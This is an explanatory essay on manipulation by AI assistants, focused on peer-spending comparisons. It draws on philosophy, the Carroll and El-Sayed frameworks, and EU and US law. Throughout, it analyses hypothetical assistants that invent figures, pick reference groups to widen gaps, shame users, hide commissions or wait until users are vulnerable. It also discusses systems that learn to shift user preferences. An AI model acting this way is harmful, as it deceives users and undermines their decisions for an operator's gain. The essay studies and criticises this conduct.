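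**Must it cause harm?** The friends who posted the articles did the drinker a favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the more serious example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into staying away. Most people would probably forgive the friend but still think it would have been better to help her another way. If so, something is wrong with manipulation even when it helps the person.

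Sunstein argues that manipulation is wrong because it fails to respect people's autonomy and dignity. He adds that manipulated choices may serve the manipulator's welfare at the expense of the chooser's. The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts the claim about autonomy. She argues that a manipulated person still makes a choice, and that people often welcome some manipulation, for instance in courtship. One could reply that people who choose based on false information are less able to get what they want, even though the choice is still theirs.

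Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. It would be hard to object, for example, if an interrogator manipulated a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden. A common view is that there is a presumption against manipulation, which other considerations can outweigh or, as with misdirection in a game, cancel. Cohen goes further and says that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because he counts as manipulation the small things people do to put each other at ease. Sophie Gibert (2023) holds that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that it is wrong only when it violates some other right. Her critics ask which right the less obvious cases violate.

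### Does a manipulator have to mean it?

Susser and his co-authors think manipulation has to be intentional, because people expect to be affected by many things they don't notice, but not by someone secretly interfering with their decisions. Others require less. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how you get them to do it, even if you aren't aware of wanting it. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Joan is plausibly manipulating them even though she doesn't consciously intend to.

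Joan at least has a mind that might hold an unconscious motive. It is less clear how to judge software that tries out different notifications and keeps whichever ones bring people back. It could easily end up sending messages that we would call guilt trips if a person had written them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several possible responses.

- Manipulation never required intent, so the software manipulates its users.
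- Manipulation does require intent, so it doesn't.
- The software manipulates people only in a looser sense, or does something that resembles manipulation.
- What matters is a lack of concern for how the influence works, and this may be found in the software or in designers who took too little care.

If software cannot manipulate, then a salesman and a chatbot could send the same customer the same message, with the same effect, and only the salesman would have manipulated the customer. Blaming careless designers avoids this odd result and identifies someone who can fix the problem. This approach works less well when the designers took reasonable care and the system still learned to manipulate people.

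In 2021, Klenk suspected that machines may be unable to influence people without manipulating them, because they can't grasp what it is for something to be a reason and so can't aim to reveal one. Language models now explain reasons at length, so this obstacle looks smaller, but a model that can state a good reason hasn't necessarily chosen its words to reveal that reason.

### Incentives and planning in place of a state of mind

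Carroll and colleagues want a description of AI manipulation that researchers could test without settling whether machines have minds. They analyse it in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an **incentive** to influence people in some way if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. Suppose a video service rewards its recommendation system for the total time a user spends watching over a year. One arrow runs from the system's recommendations to the user's tastes, and another from those tastes to future watching time. This path to the reward gives the system an incentive to change the user's tastes. If the service rewarded it only for the next click, it would have much less to gain from changing them slowly.

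An incentive to manipulate doesn't prove that a system manipulates, since the system may never have learned to act on it. An incentive isn't strictly necessary either, because an untrained system generating random output could, in principle, produce a manipulative statement by chance.

For this reason Carroll and colleagues add **intent**, which they define without reference to consciousness. A system intends an effect if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The definition is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents. One way to look for planning is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts. A chatbot that uses guilt to stop people from leaving, and switches to flattery when guilt doesn't work, behaves as though it were planning to keep them there.

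Other proposed tests are harder to carry out. One treats an action as intended if the system had alternatives and none was better, given its goals and its picture of the world. Researchers can't directly observe either of these in a language model. There is also no agreed threshold for how much planning counts. Carroll and colleagues stress that describing a system as having intent doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility.

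**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they are aware is unreliable, because they may misunderstand the system or say yes just because somebody asked. It is also unclear whether, to count as aware, they would need to know how the system was trained, how it picks its messages, or only that it exists.

Carroll and colleagues nonetheless think that covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. The parent worn down by nagging is a problem for this argument, since "persuaded" and "coerced" both seem wrong. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies the same analysis to European legislation, treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

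To measure harm, researchers have to compare what happened to people with what would have happened without the system. For a video service, that could mean showing videos in random order, showing the newest first, or using a competitor's recommendations, and each comparison gives a different result. People's tastes and opinions also change on their own. Deciding which changes are harmful is a value judgement, and for political opinions it would be bitterly disputed. Researchers could avoid that judgement by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but then a tutoring program that puts maths exercises in the best order would count as manipulating its pupils' beliefs.

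Carroll and colleagues don't combine the four lines into a definition. Their analysis of incentives is the most practical contribution, because a developer can examine what a system is rewarded for before anybody uses it.

### Judging the message

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) avoids the question of intent by classifying an AI's outputs as manipulative if they meet three conditions.

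1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change the user's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
2. It does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
3. It is likely to damage the user's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making.

A rationally persuasive output meets the first condition by giving the user relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

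El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm caused by the *process* of persuasion from harm caused by its *outcome*. An assistant might use sound arguments to convince a user to count calories, without knowing that the user is already underweight. The outcome would be harmful even though the process was fine. If the assistant invented a disease to frighten a healthy user into taking a daily walk, the process would be harmful even if the walks did the user good. El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process, partly because outcomes vary from person to person. They also think that AI companies have neglected process, since company policies mostly forbid particular outcomes, such as encouraging self-harm.

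Their paper lists mechanisms that developers could look for and ranks them by the risk of process harm. Deception and "manipulative strategies", such as threats and gaslighting, rank highest. Building trust, seeming human, and changing how a choice is presented, including through cherry-picked information and carefully chosen reference points, rank in the middle. Personalisation ranks lowest because fitting a good argument to someone's interests does no harm in itself, although it can make the other mechanisms more effective.

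One of the manipulative strategies is "social conformity pressure". An AI might warn users that their friends will disapprove, claim that most of society would oppose their decision, or make statements about what most other people do. What most people do can be a relevant fact, so the same true sentence could count as rational persuasion or as a manipulative strategy. This is a weakness in the scheme that matters for peer comparison. The classification depends on the third condition, whether the influence damages someone's decision-making, and philosophers disagree about that question. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, giving the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise while also making a client ashamed of their body.

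They also focus on process because, they say, there is widespread agreement about its harms. People do broadly agree that manipulation is bad, but they agree much less about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

Requiring that an output be likely to influence the user creates another problem. A guilt trip too clumsy to work on anyone would not be manipulative by this definition, though we would still blame a person who tried it.

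The two approaches can miss different things. Suppose a shopping assistant has learned from millions of conversations which true facts make people buy, and mentions only those. Each message might pass El-Sayed and colleagues' test on its own, but Carroll and colleagues' questions about incentives and planning would reveal the pattern. If a chatbot once repeats a guilt-tripping line from a novel in its training data, El-Sayed and colleagues' test would catch the manipulative line, but Carroll and colleagues' questions might miss it because nothing in the system was aimed at influencing the user. A developer who wants to catch both cases has to examine what the system is rewarded for as well as what it says.

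## Is it manipulative to tell people how they compare with others?

Telling someone how they compare with others usually isn't manipulative if the figure is true and the reference group makes sense, because other people's behaviour can be a reason to change one's own. But a true comparison can still be manipulative, for example if the speaker picks the group that produces the biggest gap or waits until the listener is too miserable to think clearly.

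Most of the philosophical debate concerns nudges in general. Critics object that nudges bypass people's reasoning. Many defenders concede this, but reply that something will always influence people's choices, so it may as well be something helpful. Others deny that nudges bypass reasoning, and their argument applies especially well to telling people how they compare with others.

### Other people as evidence

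Levy (2022) argues in *Bad Beliefs* that most nudges work by giving people evidence. Some evidence bears directly on a question, as fingerprints do on who committed a murder. Higher-order evidence concerns how well someone has judged the question, or which answer the facts support. Suppose some friends are splitting a restaurant bill equally, and one works out that each person owes $43 while another gets $45. The disagreement doesn't show who made the mistake, but it gives both of them a reason to check. Someone who disagrees with all seven other people at the table has an even stronger reason to check.

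Levy thinks researchers sometimes mistake this kind of reasoning for bias. In one experiment, 54% of lung specialists ordered a CT scan for a patient. Other specialists read that a doctor had already ordered the scan but it hadn't been done yet, and only 29% cancelled it. The researchers thought the earlier order should have made no difference. Levy replies that when a question divides experts almost evenly, a colleague's decision is worth taking into account.

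On this view, users who spend $420 a month on takeaway food learn something relevant when they hear that similar people spend $300. They may have assumed that living in their city required spending that much. Martin Wilkinson, a political theorist at the University of Auckland, describes getting a water bill that showed the average use for families of various sizes. His family used more, so he looked for a leak, found one and stopped it. A takeaway comparison could similarly lead someone to discover a forgotten delivery subscription they are still paying for.

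Levy also argues that people don't simply obey nudges. Candidates listed first on a ballot gain some votes, but mainly from people who have no real preference or know little about the candidates. He takes this as a sign that voters treat the order as a weak recommendation and weigh it against what else they know. If comparisons work the same way, they should have little effect on users who have already thought carefully about their spending.

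However, other people's spending is weaker evidence than a friend's arithmetic. The friends in the restaurant were answering the same question, but people who order takeaways aren't working out how much this user should order. They may have bigger kitchens or enjoy cooking. Levy accepts that people often know their own values and preferences better than anyone else does. He also says that the number of people who agree matters more when they judge independently, and a hundred customers responding to the same discount haven't judged independently.

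Levy's wider theory is controversial. In his reply to philosophers who commented on the book, Levy says that several of them rejected its central claim, that most people with bad beliefs reached them through rational processes.

Even if Levy is right that nudges give people evidence, that doesn't make every nudge acceptable, because lies can also give people evidence. He accepts that salespeople and advertisers use recommendations to manipulate. Parmer (2023) points out in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* that even when a nudged person reasons well, the designer can rely on that reasoning to steer them towards the designer's own ends. Levy's argument shows that a comparison can give someone a reason, but we still have to ask whether it's a good reason and why the speaker offered it.

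### When the outcome depends on others

Other people's behaviour matters more when everyone gains by cooperating. Suppose ten households share a well during a drought. Saving water costs a household $10 in inconvenience and is worth $3 to each of the ten. If they all save, each gains $20, and if nobody saves, nobody gains. A household that saves alone loses $7, while one that doesn't save when the other nine do gains $27. Economists call this a social dilemma, because a purely selfish household does better by not saving, whatever the others do, yet all ten are worse off if nobody saves than if everyone does.

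In *Social Nudges*, Nagatsu (2015) defends using comparison in such cases. Experiments suggest that many people are conditional cooperators, who will do their share if they expect enough others to do theirs. When they read "Most of your neighbours are saving water", they learn that others are cooperating, and so they cooperate too. Nagatsu sees this as ordinary practical reasoning, even if it happens unconsciously. He has little sympathy for people who complain that a nudge made them contribute when they would rather have just benefited from everyone else's efforts.

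This is a good defence of messages about water in a drought, and probably of those about tax or electricity. It doesn't extend to takeaway food, because nobody is relying on the user to order less. The defence there has to rest on a weaker claim, that other people's habits are evidence about what would be good for the user. Nagatsu also notes that nudging people for their own good is a problem because some really do prefer the choice that most people would regret. A nurse on night shifts may know exactly what takeaways cost and think them worth it. Nudges can still sway people like this, who are no better than others at resisting them.

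### The charge of manipulation

Hausman and Welch (2010) made an influential case against nudges, which *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes at length. They argue that a government should be reluctant to influence its citizens except by rational persuasion. In their view, a nudge that exploits flaws in people's judgement leaves all their options open but replaces their decision with the nudger's.

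Hausman and Welch compare a seat-belt law with an imaginary subliminal message that gets television viewers to brush their teeth. The law restricts drivers, but a driver who obeys it knows why she is putting on the belt. Hausman and Welch think the message might be the greater threat to liberty in a broad sense, even though it would restrict nobody, because viewers would lose control over their own deliberation.

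Hausman and Welch accept that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, so arranging it to encourage healthy eating may be no worse than arranging it at random. A comparison is much easier to avoid. An assistant can tell users that they spent $420 on takeaways without mentioning what their peers spent, so an operator that adds the peer figure needs a stronger justification than the cafeteria does.

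**Conformity and shame.** A comparison may work because people are embarrassed or want to fit in, even if it gives them no better reason for their choice. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri describes an example in *Norm nudging and twisting preferences* (2023). Guests at an American hotel used fewer towels after learning that most other guests reused theirs, and even fewer when the message referred to guests who had stayed in the same room. Better evidence doesn't easily explain the extra effect, because a room's previous guests are no better a guide to towel use than the hotel's other guests. Bicchieri suggests that sharing the same circumstances may have created a common identity.

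The comparison on Wilkinson's water bill led him to find a leak, while other customers might have used less water just to comply with the norm. He thinks one could call those customers manipulated but not him, although they all got the same bill. If so, we can't tell whether the message is manipulative just by reading it. Wilkinson looks instead at the sender's intentions, particularly whether the sender was trying to control what people did.

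This reply holds for a sender who only wants to inform people, but not for an operator that has tested several wordings, found that one works mainly by embarrassing people, and kept it for that reason.

According to Bicchieri, when people learn that something is common, they often infer that others approve of it. A bare average can therefore come across as a recommendation that the speaker never has to defend. Nagatsu thinks the inference is reasonable for littering, because littering is illegal and people already condemn it. It is much less reasonable for takeaway food. If most people spend $300, that is little evidence that they disapprove of spending $420.

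The average can also be a bad standard. If most people save too little for retirement, someone who saves 4% of their pay when their peers save 2% will hear that they are doing well, which might reassure them when they ought to worry. According to Bicchieri, telling people that corruption is widespread backfires even if the message adds that others disapprove of it, because hearing how common corruption is makes it seem normal.

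People don't always take such information at face value, though. In an experiment by Bicchieri and two colleagues, participants heard about a game in which players could earn money by lying about a die roll. When participants were told that most players disapproved of lying, they inferred that a considerable number had lied anyway. An assistant can also discourage people from treating the average as a target by saying that it isn't one.

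A speaker can change a comparison by choosing a different group to compare someone with. Every comparison needs some group, so choosing one isn't wrong in itself, but the speaker's reason for choosing it matters. When comparing food spending, it makes sense to choose a group based on living costs and household size, because both are relevant to what someone might sensibly spend. Wanting a bigger reaction from the user is a bad reason to choose a group. One test is whether the speaker would have used the same group if the gap had turned out to be small.

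Bicchieri advises policymakers to choose the reference group carefully and to test different wordings before using a message widely. This is sensible advice for making a message effective, but the wording that changes behaviour most may not be the one that informs people best. She also points out that phrases such as "the majority" are ambiguous and could mean 51% or 90%. A speaker can exploit that ambiguity, and so can a listener who wants an excuse to ignore the message.

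The defence and the charge can both be right, because a comparison can give someone a reason and also push them harder than that reason warrants. I would not classify the practice as a whole, because whether it is manipulative depends on facts that differ from one message to the next.

### Does it still work if people know?

Critics often complain that nudges "work best in the dark", as *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare* notes. If nudges stopped working once people knew about them, that would suggest they depended on concealment.

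Two well-known experiments, however, found that defaults still influenced people who were told about them. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a form stating what medical care they would want if they became too ill to decide. The form had one answer already selected, and this default influenced people's choices even when the researchers told them about it, either beforehand or afterwards with a chance to revise their answers. In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Bruns and colleagues used a default to raise laboratory participants' contributions to cutting carbon emissions. Telling participants about the default's possible influence, its purpose or both did not significantly weaken the effect.

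These experiments are only indirect evidence about comparison, since both tested defaults, which can influence people who never notice them. A user has to read a comparison for it to work, but the assistant can still hide how it picked the group and who benefits. Nobody seems to have tested a disclosure such as "we tried 20 groups and chose the one that made your spending look worst", which would presumably ruin the comparison's effect.

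The closest evidence comes from the chatbot experiment in which labels revealing a harmful hidden aim greatly reduced the chatbot's influence. Perhaps disclosure greatly weakens nudges that people would object to but has little effect on those they don't mind. Disclosure would then be a useful test, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this pattern.

A nudge that still works after people are told about it isn't necessarily a good one. As the title of the paper on nudging against consent indicates, nudges can work on people who haven't agreed to them and still leave them worse off. John (2023), in *The ethics of self-aware behavioural public policies*, says it would seem ethically better to tell people that they are being nudged, and asks whether policies that do so differ from ordinary nudges. Telling people at least lets them object, but it doesn't help much if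 they are too tired to care or don't read the notice.

### Do people mind?

People around the world broadly support nudges by governments, particularly when the alternative is a tax or a regulation, according to *What Is a Nudge?*, an introduction from BehavioralEconomics.com. Support varies between countries and depends on who is doing the nudging. For *Trusting Nudges?*, Sunstein, Reisch and Kaiser (2019) surveyed people in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, South Korea and the United States about 15 nudges concerning health, the environment and safety. Majorities in all five countries approved of every nudge, and people who trusted public institutions were more likely to approve.

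These surveys are weak evidence about comparisons from a company's AI assistant. They covered public policies with aims that most people share, and someone who trusts the health ministry may not trust a budgeting app. In *Norm-nudging*, Bicchieri and Dimant warn that people may see messages about social norms as manipulative or coercive.

People who have received comparisons are divided, and the Los Angeles doctors were more likely to oppose them than the New York gas customers were. This may be because people mind a comparison more when it comes from an employer than from a utility, or because the doctors' emails judged their professional work, which is more personal than gas use.

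Public support can't settle whether a particular message is manipulative. People may approve of comparisons because they assume the comparison group was chosen fairly. If consent makes a nudge acceptable, the person being nudged has to give it. Wilkinson argues that manipulation may not be wrong when its target agrees to it, but if 70% of people in a survey approve, the other 30% still haven't consented.

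### Six versions of the takeaway remark

Suppose a user asks an assistant how much they spent on takeaways last month, and it answers that they spent $420, 40% more than people like them. The comparison is based on real data, and the assistant uses the same matching rule for everyone. The user can ask who the other people are. The operator earns nothing from the answer, and the assistant includes the comparison because it might help the user judge their spending. This would not be manipulative under any of the five accounts described earlier, although some users might find it annoying.

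Each row of the table changes one thing about this case. The answers are my best reading of each account, and some are debatable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that disagreement over which influences are manipulative is clearest in the debate about nudges.

| What changes | Hidden influence | Too little reflection | Trickery | Pressure | Carelessness about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
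| The assistant invents the figure | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | No | Yes |
| The assistant picks the group to widen the gap | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | No | Yes |
| The user asked for help with saving | No | No | No | No | No |
| The operator earns from the user's reaction | Only if it hides this | No | Not by itself | No | Only if it chose the remark for the income |
| The assistant adds shame | No | Probably | Yes, if the shame is excessive | Yes | Probably |
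| The assistant waits until the user is low | Yes | Yes | Probably | No | Yes |

**The invented figure** is manipulative under three of the accounts. The answer is unclear under the reflection account, but only because the user might think carefully about the false number. Under the pressure account it isn't manipulative, but that account covers only one form of manipulation, so the assistant could still be manipulating the user in another way. These answers assume that the assistant invented the figure to change the user's spending. If a language model produced it by mistake, it would not be manipulation under the hidden-influence account, which requires intent. The user would still be misled, and we could still blame a developer who had done nothing to prevent it.

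**Picking the comparison group** to make the gap look large gets the same answers, even though every word is true. I think this is the most important case for AI assistants, because a fact-check might catch an invented figure but not a selectively chosen group. The user takes the gap as a sign of how unusual their spending is, when it mostly reflects how hard the assistant searched for a group that would produce it. By Levy's own reasoning this is misleading testimony, so his defence of nudges doesn't support it.

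On all five accounts, the assistant isn't being manipulative when **the user has asked for help with saving**. The request is a reason to think that spending less would be better for this user, and the average alone doesn't provide one. But the request doesn't justify every method, just as someone who asks a friend for help with losing weight hasn't agreed to be insulted. The request also has to be genuine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, many medical ethicists hold that manipulation undermines consent, and an assistant couldn't rely on a request it had provoked by frightening the user about money.

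A comparison isn't manipulative just because the operator earns money from it. Suppose the operator receives a commission whenever a user who has seen the comparison signs up for a meal-kit service. The user might save money, and Congiu and Moscati (2022), in *A Review of Nudges*, recognise commercial nudges that benefit both the retailer and the customer. But the commission gives the operator a reason to show the comparison whether or not it helps the user. On Klenk's account, the question is whether the operator would have kept a remark that sold just as many meal kits but told the user nothing useful. Parmer also describes this danger, since the user could reason perfectly well and still end up serving the operator's purpose.

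Sunstein treats the rule against manipulation as a rule of thumb that can lead to serious errors when the manipulator is well informed and cares about the person being influenced. An operator that earns commission may know a great deal about its users, but it has a financial reason to care about sales instead.

The accounts differ most on **added shame**. Suppose the assistant continues, "Most people your age have learned to cook." On the hidden-influence account this isn't manipulation, because nothing is hidden. On the pressure account it is, because the user can no longer keep ordering without feeling childish. On the trickery account, the answer depends on whether the shame is appropriate. Someone who spends a friend's rent money on restaurants perhaps ought to feel ashamed, but it is hard to see why someone who pays their own bills should. I would call the remark manipulative, since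 it adds no information about the user's budget and its only evident purpose is to make them feel bad. A reader who thinks manipulation has to be hidden could call it bullying instead, and would have just as much reason to object.

**Waiting until the user is low** is the only change that four of the five accounts condemn without serious doubt. Suppose the assistant infers from the user's messages that they have just gone through a break-up, and brings up the comparison that evening because they are more likely to act on it. The figure is still true. Levy argues that it's rational to rely more on other people's advice when tired or distracted, just as it is when facing someone with more expertise. His argument could be used to defend the assistant, but it makes the timing worse, because if people reasonably trust others more when they can't think clearly, a speaker who waits for that moment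 is taking advantage of their trust.

An assistant could combine several of these changes in one remark. For example, it might earn a commission on meal kits and have 20 reference groups to choose from when a user asks for help saving money. The user's request would not excuse a rigged comparison, and it would make the rigging harder to detect because the user would expect the assistant to be on their side.

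## What do existing laws and company rules say?

A true comparison with a sensible reference group is legal in the European Union and the United States, and the AI companies' rules described below allow it. An invented figure used to sell something is probably illegal in both places. The law is less clear on a true figure from a group that an assistant picked for its persuasive effect. Consumer law may cover it, but the clearest rules against it are those AI companies wrote for their own models, and outsiders can rarely check whether a model follows them.

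### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published on 4 February 2025, explain how the Commission interprets the ban, but they don't bind the courts.

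The ban applies only if four conditions are all met.

1. A company puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
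4. That behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Any business that offers an assistant to the public meets the first condition. Developers may experiment with manipulative techniques before release, but that exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. An operator that tests different comparisons on its customers therefore can't avoid the ban by calling the tests research.

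**The technique.** Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, like an image flashed too briefly to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques undermine people's autonomy, typically by exploiting biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. An assistant that honestly tells a user they spend 40% more on takeaway food than similar people uses none of these techniques. The user can see the claim and judge it, and the European Commission treats giving people relevant and accurate information as a sign of lawful persuasion.

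The European Commission points out that, according to the EU's Court of Justice, even accurate information may mislead people if its presentation distorts their decision. By the same reasoning, comparing someone with a rigged reference group could be a deceptive technique even if the figure is accurate.

The ban applies even if nobody intended the manipulation. It also covers techniques that a system picks up in training, for which the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues. But the Commission makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions. It is similarly lenient about false statements that a language model makes by mistake, particularly if the provider has warned users and the assistant doesn't work in a sensitive area such as health. The ban therefore probably wouldn't apply to an assistant that invented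 a peer average by mistake.

The influence must substantially impair a person's decision. Authorities normally ask how it would affect an average member of the targeted group, but they can consider its effect on a particular person if the manipulation is highly personalised. This exception matters for assistants because they can give every user a different comparison.

The Commission considers a decision informed only if people understand their options, the risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Taken literally, this standard would mean that hardly anyone makes an informed decision after talking to an assistant, so authorities will presumably apply it less strictly. A small average effect, like those in the energy trials, wouldn't be enough to clear the company, because a few people's judgement could still have been badly impaired.

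Most comparisons don't meet the **harm** condition. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, but it has to be significant. Ordering fewer takeaways isn't a harm for most people. Suppose a rigged comparison persuades a million users to pay $5 a month for a meal-planning service they don't need. Together they lose $60 million a year, but a loss of $5 a month each probably isn't significant enough. The Commission counts the number of people affected as a reason to find harm significant, but it also writes that "individual effects should be always material and significant in each case".

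Short-lived effects can count if they happen often, and psychological harm can build up over time. An assistant that shamed the same user every week would therefore be at more risk of breaking the rules than one that did it once.

A comparison could meet all four conditions if the stakes were high enough. For example, a pension company's assistant might falsely tell customers near retirement that nine in ten people their age have moved their savings into a risky fund. Some customers might then move their own savings because of this and lose much of their money. The false claim is a deceptive technique, it leaves those customers badly informed, it leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and their loss is significant.

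An underweight user might ask an assistant whether they eat more than other people their age, and the truthful answer might be yes. That answer could do serious physical harm, but it would probably not count as a manipulative technique, because it is an honest reply to a direct question. It might count as one if the assistant had noticed signs of an eating disorder and used them.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires significant harm, but the system doesn't have to impair an informed decision. Over-indebtedness and temporary unemployment can count as such a social or economic situation, but loneliness can't, because anyone may experience it. A break-up presumably can't either. To be banned, an assistant that waits for a break-up before making its comparison would therefore have to fall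 under Article 5(1)(a). The Commission gives a similar example of manipulation, in which a system secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

The Commission expects the developer of a general-purpose chatbot to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation and to forbid banned uses in its terms of use. It expects operators not to bypass those safeguards. But it wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because the fines are high.

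### Selling with a false comparison in the EU

A comparison that the AI Act doesn't prohibit can still break consumer law, which doesn't require significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits a misleading practice if it is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken, such as buying something.

The directive lists fake consumer reviews and endorsements among the practices that are always unfair. If an assistant invents a customer called Anna who halved her food bill with a meal kit, it breaks that rule. An invented average isn't a review, so an authority would have to rely on the directive's more general rules.

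Article 6 bans misleading claims, including ones that deceive through their presentation "even if the information is factually correct". This fits the search through 20 reference groups well. But the deception must also concern a subject on the article's list, such as a product's price, its benefits or the need for a service. "You spend 40% more than people like you" is a claim about the user and other people. An authority could argue that the claim exaggerates the need for a meal kit, or could instead apply the directive's general ban on practices that breach professional diligence and distort consumers' behaviour.

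Hiding a commission is easier to deal with, because failing to make a practice's commercial purpose clear can be a misleading omission. The directive also covers traders who knowingly exploit a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgement, which might include a bad break-up.

All of these rules concern traders and consumers, so they don't cover an employer whose assistant tells workers how they rank against colleagues, as the emails to the Los Angeles doctors did. The AI Act covers that assistant, but only if the harm is significant. Labour and data protection laws may also apply.

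### The Digital Fairness Act

The EU may soon replace the directive. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would move the directive's substance into a regulation that applies directly in every member state and add rules on manipulative design. Parliament and the member states' governments had not yet taken positions on 12 November, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It was still a proposal on 23 November, according to Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (2026). The regulation would apply one year after it enters into force.

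Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar rule, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that existing consumer and data protection laws cover. The new rule would apply to every trader with an online interface, so it would cover a small budgeting app. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements.

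The proposal would help with small harms to many people. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports the Commission's estimate that the proposal could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer losses each year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents, which would hardly count as significant harm to an individual under the AI Act.

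The proposal would also widen the idea of a vulnerable consumer to cover vulnerability that comes from personal circumstances, as well as from categories such as age. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes this change and notes that continuing to use a service would expressly count as a transactional decision. A message telling users that they are in the top 1% of a chatbot's users could therefore come under the law even if it sells nothing, because it may keep them using the service.

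It isn't clear how well a law about interfaces would apply to conversations. The proposal blacklists certain deceptive designs, and Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) mentions fake notifications and free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions. Inspectors can recognise such designs on a screen, but an assistant writes a new sentence for each user. A court would have to decide whether the assistant's choice of reference group is part of how the company designs or operates the interface. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal protects people well enough from AI agents.

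A policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026), written before the proposal, suggested treating the exploitation of "digital asymmetry", the advantage a company has over a user online, as a breach of professional diligence. This approach fits assistants better. An assistant that searched a user's bank records for the most alarming comparison would be exploiting that advantage, since the user can't see the other comparisons it could have chosen.

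### American law

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 5 of the AI Act. The main law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it against most kinds of business, whether or not they use AI.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. A false peer average that helps sell a meal kit would probably meet this test. A selectively chosen average might too, because a literally true statement can mislead by leaving out a fact that would correct the impression it gives. The FTC would have to argue that users take "people like you" to mean a fairly chosen group.

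The FTC's rule on fake reviews, in force since October 2024, lets the agency seek civil penalties from companies that knowingly break it. The rule covers invented reviews and testimonials, including AI-generated ones, as well as bought followers and other fake signs of influence on social media. Like the EU's ban on fake reviews, it would apply to the imaginary Anna but probably not to an invented average.

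*Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, a 2022 FTC staff report on deceptive design, comes closer to addressing peer comparison. Its examples include false claims about other shoppers' activity, such as how many are looking at the same product, and "confirm shaming", which uses shame to steer people away from a choice. The report isn't law, though, and shaming someone isn't deceptive in itself.

The FTC could instead call a practice unfair. It would then have to show that the practice causes substantial injury, that people could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. A case about the million users who each lose $5 a month would therefore have a better chance under this test than under the AI Act. The company would probably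 reply that the users could have ignored the remark, but that defence is weaker if the company concealed how it chose the group.

States also have consumer protection laws, many of them modelled on the FTC Act, which state attorneys general can enforce. Newer laws on AI mostly address more serious dangers. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, has a section on manipulating human behaviour, but it covers only systems intentionally aimed at encouraging self-harm, violence or crime. California's law on companion chatbots, in effect since the same month, covers bots that meet people's social needs and requires measures such as a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Neither law would normally apply to a remark about takeaway food.

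The table applies EU and US consumer law to versions of that remark. In each version, the operator earns a commission on meal kits, makes the remark to sell them, and discloses the commission unless noted otherwise. No court appears to have decided such a case, so the entries are interpretations of the general rules.

| The assistant... | EU unfair-practices rules | US FTC Act |
|---|---|---|
| gives a true figure, with the same matching rule for everyone | Allowed | Allowed |
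| invents the figure | Probably misleading | Probably deceptive |
| picks the group to widen the gap | Arguably misleading | Arguably deceptive |
| hides the commission | Probably a misleading omission | Probably deceptive |
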